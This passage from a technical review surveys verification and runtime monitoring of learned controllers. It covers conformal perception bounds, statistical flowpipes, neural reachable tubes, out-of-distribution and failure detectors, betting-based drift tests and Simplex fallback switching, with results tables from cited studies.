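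These techniques only delay the growth. Xu and colleagues write that reachability tools for neural controllers still scale poorly to systems with many state variables and to long horizons, mainly because the networks are highly nonlinear.

Xu and colleagues try to make the problem easier by computing sets before they train the controller. Working backwards from the target, they find, for each step, a safe set of states from which some permitted command leads into the next set, whatever the disturbance. They then train a network to steer from each set towards the centre of the next. A safe command always exists within these sets, but the network may not output it, so they check the trained controller with conformal prediction, which gives a statistical guarantee.

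### Sensors that no equation describes

The three operations above assume that the controller receives the true state, but a real racing car may steer by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser rays. To verify such a car, an engineer also needs a model of what each ray measures from every position in the set. The engineer can compute this distance geometrically for an ideal ray, which travels straight to the nearest wall and back.

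Models based on ray tracing cannot easily account for LiDAR reflections, according to *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites a 2020 verification case study by Ivanov and others of an autonomous racing car with a neural network controller. A ray that glances off a shiny wall can return a false distance. A proof that assumes ideal rays does not cover the command that the network then gives, even if the network and the car's dynamics match the model perfectly.

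Waite and colleagues avoid modelling the sensor. They treat the perception network's estimate as the true value plus an error:

$$y_t = g(x_t) + v_t$$

Here g(x) is the quantity the controller needs, such as the car's position, and v is the perception error. Conformal prediction bounds v, and a verifier then treats v as a disturbance of limited size, without examining the images or the perception network. According to a note from the University of Florida, this kind of approach can handle networks of any size, including large models that control robots from images, and engineers can also apply the bound at the controller level. A large network is no harder to verify this way, but if it makes large errors, the bound is wide and the reachable sets may be too large to prove anything.

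### Perception bounds that depend on the state

A single bound on v for the whole run would have to be large enough for the hardest situation, even where a smaller bound would do. For example, a racing car may locate itself well on a straight but badly near a corner. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the state space into M regions and calibrate a bound for each.

1. Set aside some runs and use them to choose the regions.
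2. For each remaining calibration run, record the largest perception error that occurred while the system was in region i. This is the run's score for that region.
3. Compute a conformal bound $C_i$ from these scores, with failure probability $\delta_i$. The values of $\delta_i$ add up to δ.
4. Run the verifier. Whenever the reachable set touches region i, allow an error of up to $C_i$ there.

By the union bound, all the error bounds hold throughout a run with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the worst-case analysis applies, so the run stays inside the reachable sets.

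The choice of regions affects the result because an early error enlarges every later set. Waite and colleagues score each candidate division into regions by the size of its bounds, giving more weight to early time steps and to regions that runs visit often. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, searches for a division with a low score.

The method was tested on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One network estimates the car's position from an image, and a second chooses the thrust from that estimate and the true velocity. On a track 1.8 units long, the widest reachable set measured 0.203 with seven equal regions and 0.115 with seven optimised regions. Adding regions did not always help, since the width was 0.230 with four equal regions and 0.520 with five.

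*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to regions in several dimensions and let the failure probability differ between regions. The table shows the paper's Mountain Car results with equal failure probabilities and a 95% target. The last row shows the best result from bounds that vary by time step, using the method of Cleaveland and colleagues.

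| Perception bounds | Total width of sets, 90 steps | Widest set | Verification time (hours) | Test runs within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116.4 | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107.3 | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| By time step | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |

Using seven regions reduced the total width by about a fifth but took five times as long. When a reachable set crosses a border between regions, the verifier has to follow each side separately, so adding borders increases the computation.

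Both papers say this test involves a distribution shift, because the perception network learned from sharp images with varied contrast and the test runs used blurred ones. But the calibration runs also used blurred images. The test therefore shows, as expected, that conformal bounds remain valid when the network performs badly, but not what happens when the blur appears only after calibration.

### A racing car with many branches

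Geng and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car, using car parameters from the study by Ivanov and others. A network and a filter estimate the car's heading and distance from a reference path using 21 LiDAR readings. A simple formula, rather than a network, then turns the wheels fully left or right (15 degrees), depending on the sign of the combined error.

This rule is hard to verify. If the possible errors include both positive and negative values, the car might steer either way, and the verifier has to follow both branches. Each branch can split again at the next step, so 50 steps could produce 2⁵⁰ branches, or about a million billion. Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by grouping those whose sets have nearby centres and enclosing each group in one larger set. The table shows the effect of this limit for bounds with nine regions.

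| Maximum branches per step | Time (hours) | Closest verified distance to a wall (cm) | Total area of sets (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49.3 | 8.99 | 3.885 |
| 50 | 73.7 | 19.92 | 3.063 |
| 100 | 109.4 | 20.95 | 2.614 |
| 300 | 212.5 | 20.95 | 2.456 |
| 500 | 335.8 | 20.95 | 2.446 |

Allowing more than 100 branches did not improve the verified distance to the wall. The car comes closest just after the corner, and most of the branching happens later. An engineer who only needs to know whether the car clears the wall could therefore limit the branches to 100 and save at least half the time.

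The regions themselves helped much less than on Mountain Car. With up to 300 branches, the nine regions gave a total area of 2.456 m², while the best bounds by time step gave 2.469 m². The verified distance to the wall improved by about 1 cm. The half-percent reduction in area is hardly significant, although Geng and colleagues describe the reduction in set size as significant in both case studies. The regional bounds did cover more test runs, 97.5% compared with 94.6%.

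All of these runs were simulated, and Waite and colleagues leave transfer from a simulator or laboratory to the deployed system for future work. An engineer could correct each regional bound for a shift of size ε, but dividing the bound into regions reduces the largest shift the correction can handle. With δ = 0.05 shared equally among nine regions, ε would have to be below 0.0056, whereas a single score per run over all regions would keep the limit at 0.05.

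The method also requires calibration runs with the same controller as the deployed system. A controller that takes corners more tightly would reach different positions and receive different LiDAR readings, so its perception errors could exceed the calibrated bounds.

### Flowpipes without known dynamics

The verifier in these studies needs equations for the car's motion. Many simulators contain lookup tables or proprietary code, so an engineer can run them but cannot write down the equations. Hashemi and colleagues compute a flowpipe from simulated runs alone and allow for the difference between simulator and reality.

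The first step is to train a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts a whole run from its starting state. Predicting all the steps at once avoids feeding each prediction into the next, which would make errors accumulate. Training minimises a high quantile of the largest scaled error in a run. Minimising the average squared error is more common, but it can leave a few runs with very large errors, and those runs would determine how much the flowpipe has to be widened. Training also limits how strongly the network can magnify small changes in the starting state, because magnification would enlarge the computed sets.

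Next, a verification tool uses star sets to compute the surrogate's flowpipe, which contains the surrogate's prediction for every possible starting state. Real runs can differ from these predictions, so Hashemi and colleagues score each of K new simulated runs by its largest scaled prediction error over all state components and time steps. Robust conformal prediction turns these scores into a bound C that allows for a shift of size ε. The last step widens the flowpipe by $C\sigma_j$ in each component j, where $\sigma_j$ is that component's scale.

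The guarantee holds because any run equals its prediction plus an error. The prediction always lies in the surrogate's flowpipe, and with probability at least 1 − δ every component $j$ of the error is at most $C\sigma_j$, in which case the run lies in the widened flowpipe.

The main test used a simulated quadcopter with a neural network controller that holds it at a set height. Its state has 12 components, and each run has 100 steps over five seconds, so the surrogate predicts 1,200 numbers. Training on 40,000 runs took just under two hours. Computing the flowpipe took about two and a half minutes, and the conformal step took half a second.

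Without a shift, a coverage target of 99.99% requires about 10,000 calibration runs when each run has a single score. An earlier method with a separate bound for each of the 1,200 components would have needed at least 24 million. But a target this high allows almost no shift, because ε would have to be below 0.0001.

### The same correction in two systems

Hashemi and colleagues created a shift by increasing the random noise in the simulated system. They tested the quadcopter with two levels of extra noise, then the time-reversed Van der Pol system, an unstable oscillator whose runs tend to move apart. Each test compared a corrected bound with an ordinary one, using 10,000 calibration runs. In the table, score coverage is the share of shifted runs whose error stayed within C, and flowpipe coverage is the share that stayed inside the widened flowpipe.

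| System | Target | Assumed ε | Score coverage, corrected | Score coverage, ordinary | Flowpipe coverage, corrected | Flowpipe coverage, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 80% | 0.15 | 88.58% | 70.86% | 100% | 100% |
| Quadcopter, more noise | 70% | 0.25 | 80.50% | 49.64% | 100% | 100% |
| Oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 95.87% | 55.73% | 95.91% | 56.52% |

In the first quadcopter test, the ordinary bound failed for about 29% of runs, but all 10,000 test runs stayed inside its flowpipe. The flowpipe still contained the failed runs because it has to cover every starting state at once, and each position and velocity component could start anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose that, at some step, the predicted heights across these starting states range from −1 m to 1 m, and the error bound is 0.3 m. The flowpipe then extends from −1.3 m to 1.3 m. A run with a predicted height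 of 0 m and a true height of 0.8 m exceeds the error bound by 0.5 m but remains well inside the flowpipe.

Hashemi and colleagues used the faster, approximate star method on 64 parts of the starting set. The approximation adds more slack by making the surrogate's flowpipe larger than the true range of its predictions.

The oscillator had almost no such slack. Its runs started in a square with sides of only 0.005, and the analysis used the exact star method. The predictions for different starting states were therefore close together, and a run that broke its error bound usually left the flowpipe too. This is why score coverage and flowpipe coverage are nearly equal in the last row, and why coverage met the target with the correction but fell 20 percentage points short without it.

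The slack in the quadcopter's flowpipes depends on where flights start, so it does not show that the correction is unnecessary. If every flight at the new site started at the edge of the permitted set, an outward error could take the drone out of the flowpipe immediately. A safety argument should not rely on this slack, which the guarantee does not require.

The corrected bound for the oscillator covered far more runs than its 77% target. The correction raised the calibration level to 99.5% in case the shift moved as many runs as possible beyond C, but at that level the extra noise lowered coverage by less than 4 points. At the 77% level, the noise lowered coverage by about 21 points, which is almost the full size of the shift and therefore almost the largest loss the theory allows. How much the same shift lowers coverage thus depends on where C lies among the scores.

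These tests don't show how to find ε for a real machine. Hashemi and colleagues chose ε first, then adjusted the noise to keep the shift just below it. They checked this by comparing scores from 300,000 simulated runs, which gave estimated shifts of 0.1445 and 0.2395 for the quadcopter and 0.2085 for the oscillator. They could do this only because "deployment" was a second simulator.

### Tighter widening

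The follow-up paper, *PCA-DDReach*, identifies two causes of unnecessary width. First, a surrogate that predicts a long run is a large network, which makes exact analysis impractical. The new method uses many small networks, which engineers can train and analyse independently. Each network predicts one segment of the run directly from the starting state, so errors do not build up from one segment to the next.

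Second, the original method widens the flowpipe equally in both directions along each state component. If the surrogate always predicts a position 0.2 m to 0.4 m too far left, the original method adds 0.4 m on both sides, although the true position is never to the left of the prediction. The new method shifts the flowpipe by the average error, 0.3 m, and then adds only 0.1 m on each side. It also rotates the widening box to align with the directions in which errors vary most, which it finds with principal component analysis. If errors in height and speed usually occur together, a tilted box can cover them with much less empty space.

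The largest test was a simulated vehicle powertrain with 27 state components and 4,000 time steps. The method needed 4,000 separate set calculations, averaging 0.064 seconds each. The coverage target was 95% and the assumed shift was 0.04, close to the 0.05 at which no finite bound is possible. Tighter boxes make the correction less conservative, but they cannot change this limit.

### Neural reachable tubes

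A flowpipe starts from a given set and shows where the system can go. An engineer may instead want to know which starting states are safe. Let d(x) be the distance from state x to the unsafe region, negative inside it, and let $V_t(x)$ be the smallest such distance during the rest of the run if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. At the last step, V equals d. At earlier steps,

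$$V_t(x) = \min\Big(d(x),\; \max_a \min_w V_{t+1}\big(f(x,a)+w\big)\Big).$$

A state is safe if V is positive. The states where V is negative or zero form the backward reachable tube, from which no choice of commands guarantees that the system avoids the unsafe region. Choosing the maximizing command at each step gives a controller. In continuous time, the rule for V becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi equation.

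The classical way to solve the equation is to compute V on a grid, which becomes impossible as the number of state variables grows. Three cars that each have two position coordinates and a heading need nine variables. With 50 values for each variable, the grid has about 2 × 10^15 points.

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network. Hashemi and colleagues describe it as a neural solver for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability in high-dimensional systems, and note that it still requires the system's dynamics. Training adjusts the network until it approximately satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled states and times. Because the solution is approximate, the network can classify a dangerous state as safe.

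This is why Lin and Bansal tested the network's answers by simulation. For three cars, they report that at least 99.979% of the region marked as safe is safe. That figure holds despite the dispute over its conformal proof.

The figure does not measure how tight the tube is. A network that marked only a tiny, obviously safe region would do even better on this test but be almost useless. Engineers set the level of V above which they call a state safe. Raising it removes doubtful states near the boundary, where small errors in V matter most, but also rejects many safe states.

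The figure also depends on how often each starting state occurs. Up to 0.021% of the marked region could be unsafe. If the cars at a new site always started in the same hundredth of that region, and that hundredth contained all the unsafe states, up to 2.1% of starts would be unsafe, even with the same dynamics.

### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | What the engineer must supply | What must hold in deployment | What the guarantee covers |
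|---|---|---|---|
| Set propagation | dynamics, sensor model, disturbance limits | the model is right and every disturbance stays within its limits | every run |
| Regional perception bounds with a verifier | dynamics, calibration runs | the dynamics are right and perception errors follow the calibration distribution | a share 1 − δ of runs |
| Statistical flowpipe | a simulator, a value for ε | scores shift by at most ε | a share 1 − δ of runs |
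| Neural reachable tube with sampled tests | dynamics, disturbance model | the dynamics are right and starting states occur as often as in the test | a stated share of starting states |

The statistical flowpipe is the only method with a built-in allowance for a shift in the distribution of runs, and the only one that can work without equations for the dynamics. Its weakness is the choice of ε. Disturbance limits are easier to check because an engineer can, for example, measure the wind at the site and compare it with the limit in the proof.

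Worn motors affect the four guarantees differently. Suppose each motor delivers 10% less thrust than when new. Regional perception bounds may remain correct because the camera still works. However, the verifier combines them with the wrong dynamics, so the reachable sets may not contain the real runs. The neural tube has the same problem. A statistical flowpipe still holds if the wear moves the distribution of scores by no more than ε, but a small, steady loss of thrust on every flight could easily move it further. In set propagation, the engineer can treat the missing thrust as part of w. The proof then covers worn motors if the enlarged sets still avoid every obstacle.

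## Detecting that conditions have changed

A corrected interval remains valid under only some shifts, so engineers need to detect changes in conditions during deployment. Conditions can change in three ways. The inputs may have changed, as when a drone's camera images darken at dusk. The error rate may have risen above its limit, so that the altitude forecast misses on 20% of flights instead of 5%. Or the task may be failing, as when the drone has dropped its parcel. Any of these can happen without the other two. For example, dusk does not affect a forecast based on satellite positioning, and a drone can drop a parcel in daylight.

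### The p-value of a new run

The conformal p-value measures how unusual a new run is compared with the K calibration runs:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : R^{(i)} \ge R^{(0)}\}}{K+1}$$

The numerator counts the calibration scores at least as large as the new one, plus one for the new run itself. For example, if two of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new score, p = 3/100. If the runs are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so p is at most δ with probability at most δ. The new score exceeds C exactly when p ≤ δ. The p-value also measures how unusual a run is. With δ = 0.05, the scores of runs with p = 0.01 and p = 0.05 both exceed C, but the first run is more unusual.

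Inductive conformal anomaly detection raises an alarm when p falls below a chosen threshold. "Inductive" means the calibration data are separate from the training data, as in split conformal prediction.

### Emergency braking in the rain

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) applies this idea to a simulated car that must brake behind a stopped vehicle. The car starts about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h. One network estimates the distance from camera images 20 times a second, and another chooses the braking force. The distance network was trained on images with light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100, and its average error in testing was 0.56 m. In one run with heavier rain, which affected only the images and not the road, the error reached almost 11 m and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

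Two kinds of trained network score each image. A variational autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the image, and its score is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. Deep support vector data description (SVDD) maps the training images close to a single point, and its score is the squared distance between the mapped image and that point. Both should give high scores to images unlike the training images.

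At 20 images a second, raising an alarm whenever a single p-value falls below 0.01 would produce a false alarm every five seconds on average. The detectors therefore combine N p-values, either from N random reconstructions of the current image or from the last N images. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 simulations, 108 with light rain throughout and 92 in which the rain exceeded 20. For each N, the table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms.

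| Score | N | False alarms | Missed shifts | Average delay (frames) | Computing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 19.8 | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.7 | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.5 | 75 ms |
| SVDD | 5 | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 20.9 | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 17.8 | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 13.3 | 2 ms |

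The delays are 0.7 to 1.0 seconds, in which a car at 95 km/h travels 18 to 28 m. With N = 20, the autoencoder takes longer than the 50 ms between images, so it could not keep up on the computer used. The alarm settings were chosen by searching for an average delay below 25 frames, apparently on the same 200 simulations, so fresh runs would probably give somewhat worse results.

In a second test, a network steered a car directly from images on a road where an attacker had painted black lines. The detectors correctly flagged changed inputs in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69, so 36 of the flags would be false alarms if treated as crash warnings. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020) ties the score more closely to the braking task by using an autoencoder that also predicts the target variable.

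### Betting against unchanged conditions

Sequential tests by betting combine many p-values and can limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment. The monitor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and multiplies it after every run by a factor that is large when p is small:

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \kappa\, p_i^{\,\kappa-1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

With κ = ½, the factor is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If conditions have not changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average factor is 1, so the bets make no profit on average. If too many p-values are small, the capital grows.

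Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can produce a large capital. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, then for any β between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{Prob}(M_t \ge 1/\beta \text{ for some } t) \le \beta.$$

To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its capital reaches 100. Its expected capital is still at most 1, because no bet is profitable on average. If the capital reached 100 with probability above 1%, those cases alone would push the expected value above 1. A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs.

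After a shift, the delay depends on how fast the capital grows. If its natural logarithm rises by 0.1 per step, the capital takes ln(100)/0.1, or about 46 steps, to reach 100. Raising the threshold to 1,000 would cut the permitted false-alarm probability to 0.1% but increase the delay to about 69 steps. The delay also depends on the size of the calibration set. With K = 99, p cannot fall below 0.01, so no factor can exceed 5 when κ = ½, and the capital needs at least three steps to reach 100, however extreme the shift.

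These delays assume that the capital is still 1 when the shift occurs. With κ = ½, the logarithm of the capital falls by about 0.19 per step while conditions are unchanged. If the shift occurs after 100 such steps and the logarithm then grows by 0.1 per step, the capital needs more than 190 steps to return to 1.

One remedy is to reset the capital to 1 whenever it drops below 1. A false alarm will then occur eventually, and Ville's inequality no longer bounds its probability. A threshold of 100 still guarantees an average wait of at least 100 steps for a false alarm, which is five seconds for a monitor that checks 20 times a second. A threshold of 720,000 would guarantee an average wait of at least ten hours, but the delay in the example would grow from 46 to 135 steps.

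### When the steps depend on one another

Comparing every new run with the same calibration set makes the p-values dependent. An unlucky set of 99 runs can make later p-values generally too small, so the capital grows even though nothing has changed. Ranking each new run among all earlier ones, including those from deployment, solves this. The ranks of exchangeable runs are then independent if there are no ties. However, the comparison set then also includes runs recorded after a shift, so similar runs soon stop looking unusual.

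Successive frames of one run cause a worse problem because neighbouring images are nearly identical, so one odd object can produce small p-values for a second or more. Cai and Koutsoukos saw this when their car passed a speed limit sign. They note that a product over correlated images grows even under familiar conditions, so their SVDD detector uses only the last N images. They argue that a short window of images is close to exchangeable, but concede that the p-values in it may not be independent.

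They argue that the autoencoder's p-values are independent because the N reconstructions of an image are exchangeable. But exchangeability does not imply independence, and all the reconstructions of an unusual image tend to be poor. If ten of them each get p = 0.01, the bets with κ = ½ multiply the capital by 5¹⁰, almost ten million, even though one familiar image in a hundred might look that unusual. The low false-alarm counts for both detectors are therefore experimental results, not guarantees.

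The safest remedy is to place one bet per run, but this provides evidence only after the run has ended. To detect a change during the run, engineers can use the whole-run bound described earlier and raise an alarm as soon as the score at step t exceeds $C\sigma_t$. This causes a false alarm in at most a fraction δ of runs where conditions have not changed, however strongly the frames depend on one another. Engineers can also weaken the dependence by using only frames that are several seconds apart, but they have to justify the spacing.

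### Testing whether the error rate is too high

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, bet on the errors themselves. Let $z_t$ be 1 if the prediction at step t was wrong and 0 if it was right, and let δ be the highest acceptable error rate. The capital is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\delta)\big),$$

where the monitor chooses the stake $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1/δ, before it learns $z_i$. With δ = 0.10 and λ = 2.2, each error roughly triples the capital and each correct prediction shrinks it by 22%. If the error probability never exceeds δ, no choice of stakes makes a profit on average, so Ville's inequality applies again.

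With the best fixed stake, the 46-step example corresponds to a rise in the error rate from 10% to about 26%. A rise to 20% takes about 104 steps to detect, and a rise to 12% takes about 2,200. Timans and colleagues set the stake from the errors so far and bet nothing while the average error rate is below δ, which keeps the monitor from losing its capital when errors are rare.

This test allows steps to depend on one another, because it checks whether the error probability at each step, given everything that happened before, is at most δ. This is stricter than limiting the average error rate. In the middle of a gust, a drone's next forecast may have a 40% chance of missing, so an alarm would be correct even if the average over the flight were only 5%.

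Timans and colleagues tested the method on three data streams, with δ = 0.10 and a permitted false-alarm probability of 10%. In the first, images of house numbers gradually replaced the photographs a classifier was trained on. The second contained satellite images of land use over five years, and the third came from a naval gas turbine with a slowly deteriorating compressor. For each stream, they monitored about 100 settings of the model's decision threshold. The table compares the betting test with a plain running average of the errors, both using a window of 50 steps.

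| Data | Delay, betting test | Delay, running average | Settings with false alarms, running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 349 steps | 77 steps | 79% |
| Satellite images | 239 steps | 101 steps | 7% |
| Gas turbine | 394 steps | 146 steps | 54% |

The betting test raised no false alarms in any of these experiments. The running average appears faster than it is because an alarm raised before the limit was broken counted as a negative delay. The window also affects the guarantee. Ville's inequality still holds if the window only influences the choice of stakes, but if the monitor drops old factors from the product, the bound no longer holds over all time. None of the three tests involved a controller whose commands affect its later inputs.

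The test also requires knowing whether each prediction was wrong. A drone's forecast of its own altitude can be checked within seconds, but a pedestrian detector gets no record of the pedestrians it missed. Timans and colleagues cite two approaches that don't need labels. Amoukou and colleagues reformulated a related sequential test for unlabelled data, and Bar and colleagues look for changes in the entropy of a model's outputs, which measures how uncertain its predictions are. A monitor of this kind has to infer errors from indirect signs, and these may mislead just when the error rate rises, because networks can be confident in wrong predictions.

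### Failure detectors for robot policies

It is often hard to define what counts as an error at a single step of a robot arm's task, but people can easily judge whether the arm completed the task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which monitors policies learned from human demonstrations and needs data only from successful runs. In its most reliable version, a network turns each observation into a noise vector, and the score is the vector's squared length, which should be larger for unfamiliar observations. The alarm threshold at step t is the average score of the successful calibration runs at that step plus a margin, chosen so that a new successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability at least 1 − δ. This limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures, because the calibration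 uses no failed runs.

The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill with a two-armed robot. In simulation, the shift was created by moving the camera up 10 cm during the run. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. Using whichever score did best in each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots, but an engineer has to choose a score beforehand.

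The methods differed more clearly in speed. An earlier detector, STAC, generates 256 possible action sequences at each step and measures how much they differ from the previous ones. This took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for FAIL-Detect's best score. In nearly all simulated cases, STAC took longer on average to raise an alarm than the average successful run lasted.

Thresholds set under the original conditions worked in simulation but often not on the real robots. When the towel started crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or the cleaning towel was green instead of white or grey, most of the scores became less accurate with these thresholds, in some cases because they flagged most runs as failures. Calibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but engineers must collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged successes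 were slow and jerky enough to justify the alarm.

*SAFE* (2025) extends failure detection to vision-language-action policies on tasks the detector has not met before. Unfamiliar situations aren't always unsafe here either, so *SAFE* trains a small network on the policy's internal features from both successful and failed runs. On unseen simulated tasks, the probability that a failed run got a higher peak score than a successful one averaged 78% for the best version and 74% for the best competitor. On a real arm, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held out three tasks for testing. In two of the real failures described, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. The alarm threshold came from successful runs on familiar tasks, so its false-alarm bound doesn't strictly apply to new tasks.

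*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses this mismatch by adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over nine alarm thresholds.

| Rule | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
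| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The added runs improved the results in every column. But on the real robot with π0, flagging every run scored higher than either detector. This is partly because constant alarms get a high F1 score when more than half the runs fail, as they did here. Still, both detectors missed many failures at the thresholds tested.

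Detecting a failure is much less useful once it has happened. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore marked the moment of failure in each failed run and trained their detector on what came before it. They calibrated its threshold to keep the false-alarm rate below a set maximum and to detect at least a set share of failures in time. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of the cases in which calibration had certified a threshold, compared with 0% to 21% for earlier methods. This is a clear improvement, but the certificate was still wrong in at least 14% of those cases after the shift to new tasks.

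Even without a shift, a small calibration set adds uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task, the smallest number that gives a finite threshold at δ = 0.05. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate has about a 14% chance of exceeding 10%.

Another approach raises alarms for unusual observations and then filters them. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), a vision-language model examines each anomaly and discards those that look harmless. The filter cannot add false alarms, so any bound on them still holds, but it can discard a correct warning.

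### Changes that a detector misses

A monitor can detect a change in conditions only if the change affects its score. If a drone's motors wear down, an autoencoder that checks camera images may not flag anything, because the images look the same as before. In the earlier example of a camera that starts swapping left and right, no test on the first readings of each run can detect the fault. An attacker may also be able to find images that mislead both the controller and the detector, a possibility that Cai and Koutsoukos leave for further research.

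An alarm can also be correct but come too late. At 20 steps per second, the 46-step delay lasts 2.3 seconds. A car travelling at 97 km/h, 98 m from a stopped vehicle, would cover about 62 m in that time if it did not brake. To stop in the remaining 36 m, it would have to decelerate at slightly more than 1 g, which few ordinary cars can do even on a dry road. A test that needs 46 complete runs would not help this car, although it could warn a fleet operator.

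The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose a detector catches 75% of failures and raises no alarm on 75% of successes, which is about the accuracy of FAIL-Detect. If 20% of runs fail, about 8% of the runs without an alarm are failures. If a shift raises the failure rate to 50%, that share rises to 25%, even though the detector's accuracy has not changed. A betting test can also run for thousands of steps without an alarm while the error rate is 12% instead of the permitted 10%. An engineer should therefore not lower the assumed shift ε just because no alarm has sounded.

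## Acting on a warning

Engineers can respond to a warning by having a second controller take over or by using a filter that corrects the learned controller's commands.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture combines a learned controller, a trusted fallback controller and a decision module that chooses between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety rule, and recoverable if the fallback can start there and keep the system safe from then on. The decision module has to switch to the fallback while the state is still recoverable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

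The fallback doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it can protect against the failures of a neural network or a human. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the unconscious pilot couldn't respond to the spoken cockpit warnings. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

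Suppose a learned controller drives a car at v = 20 m/s towards a wall, and the fallback can brake at B = 5 m/s². Detecting the danger and applying the brakes takes τ = 0.5 seconds. The distance needed is

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2B} = 10 + 40 = 50 \text{ m}.$$

At 20 m/s, the car covers 50 m in 2.5 seconds, so a monitor that forecasts the learned controller's path must look at least 2.5 seconds ahead. With a horizon of 2 seconds, the monitor first predicts the collision when the car is 40 m from the wall. The car travels 10 m during the delay and hits the wall at 10 m/s. If forecast error can place the car up to 3 m too far from the wall, the alarm must come at 53 m, which requires a horizon of 2.65 seconds.

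A decision module needs a much shorter forecast if it checks whether the state is recoverable. At 20 control steps per second, the car moves 1 m per step. The module allows another step only if at least 50 m will remain afterwards, and it relies on the braking formula for everything after that step. The formula is accurate only if its value for B is accurate. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 90 m to stop, and if the module still switches at about 50 m, the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s.

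*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The researchers simulated a fault by reversing the main controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs with the dynamics used in their proof, looking one 0.05-second step ahead was enough to keep the robot within this limit, with a largest deviation of 0.98 m. They then moved to a simulator with wheel slip and noisy sensors. Each entry in the table is the largest deviation from a circular path, in metres, over 30 runs.

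| Steps ahead | Faster fallback (1.5 m/s) | Slower fallback (1.0 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Looking ten steps ahead kept the robot within the limit, and Jäger and colleagues report that this horizon was also close to what the physical robot needed. They found the number by trying several values, though, and the proof doesn't cover a robot that slips, so a more slippery surface might need more steps. Looking 15 steps ahead reduced the deviation further, but the fallback took over earlier and left the main controller less freedom to act.

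With more than one fallback controller, the robot can drift somewhat farther before it has to switch. The slower controller could recover from more states, while the faster one usually recovered sooner. When the decision module could use both, the robot drifted 0.44 m on average before switching, compared with 0.41 m with only the slower controller and 0.39 m with only the faster one.

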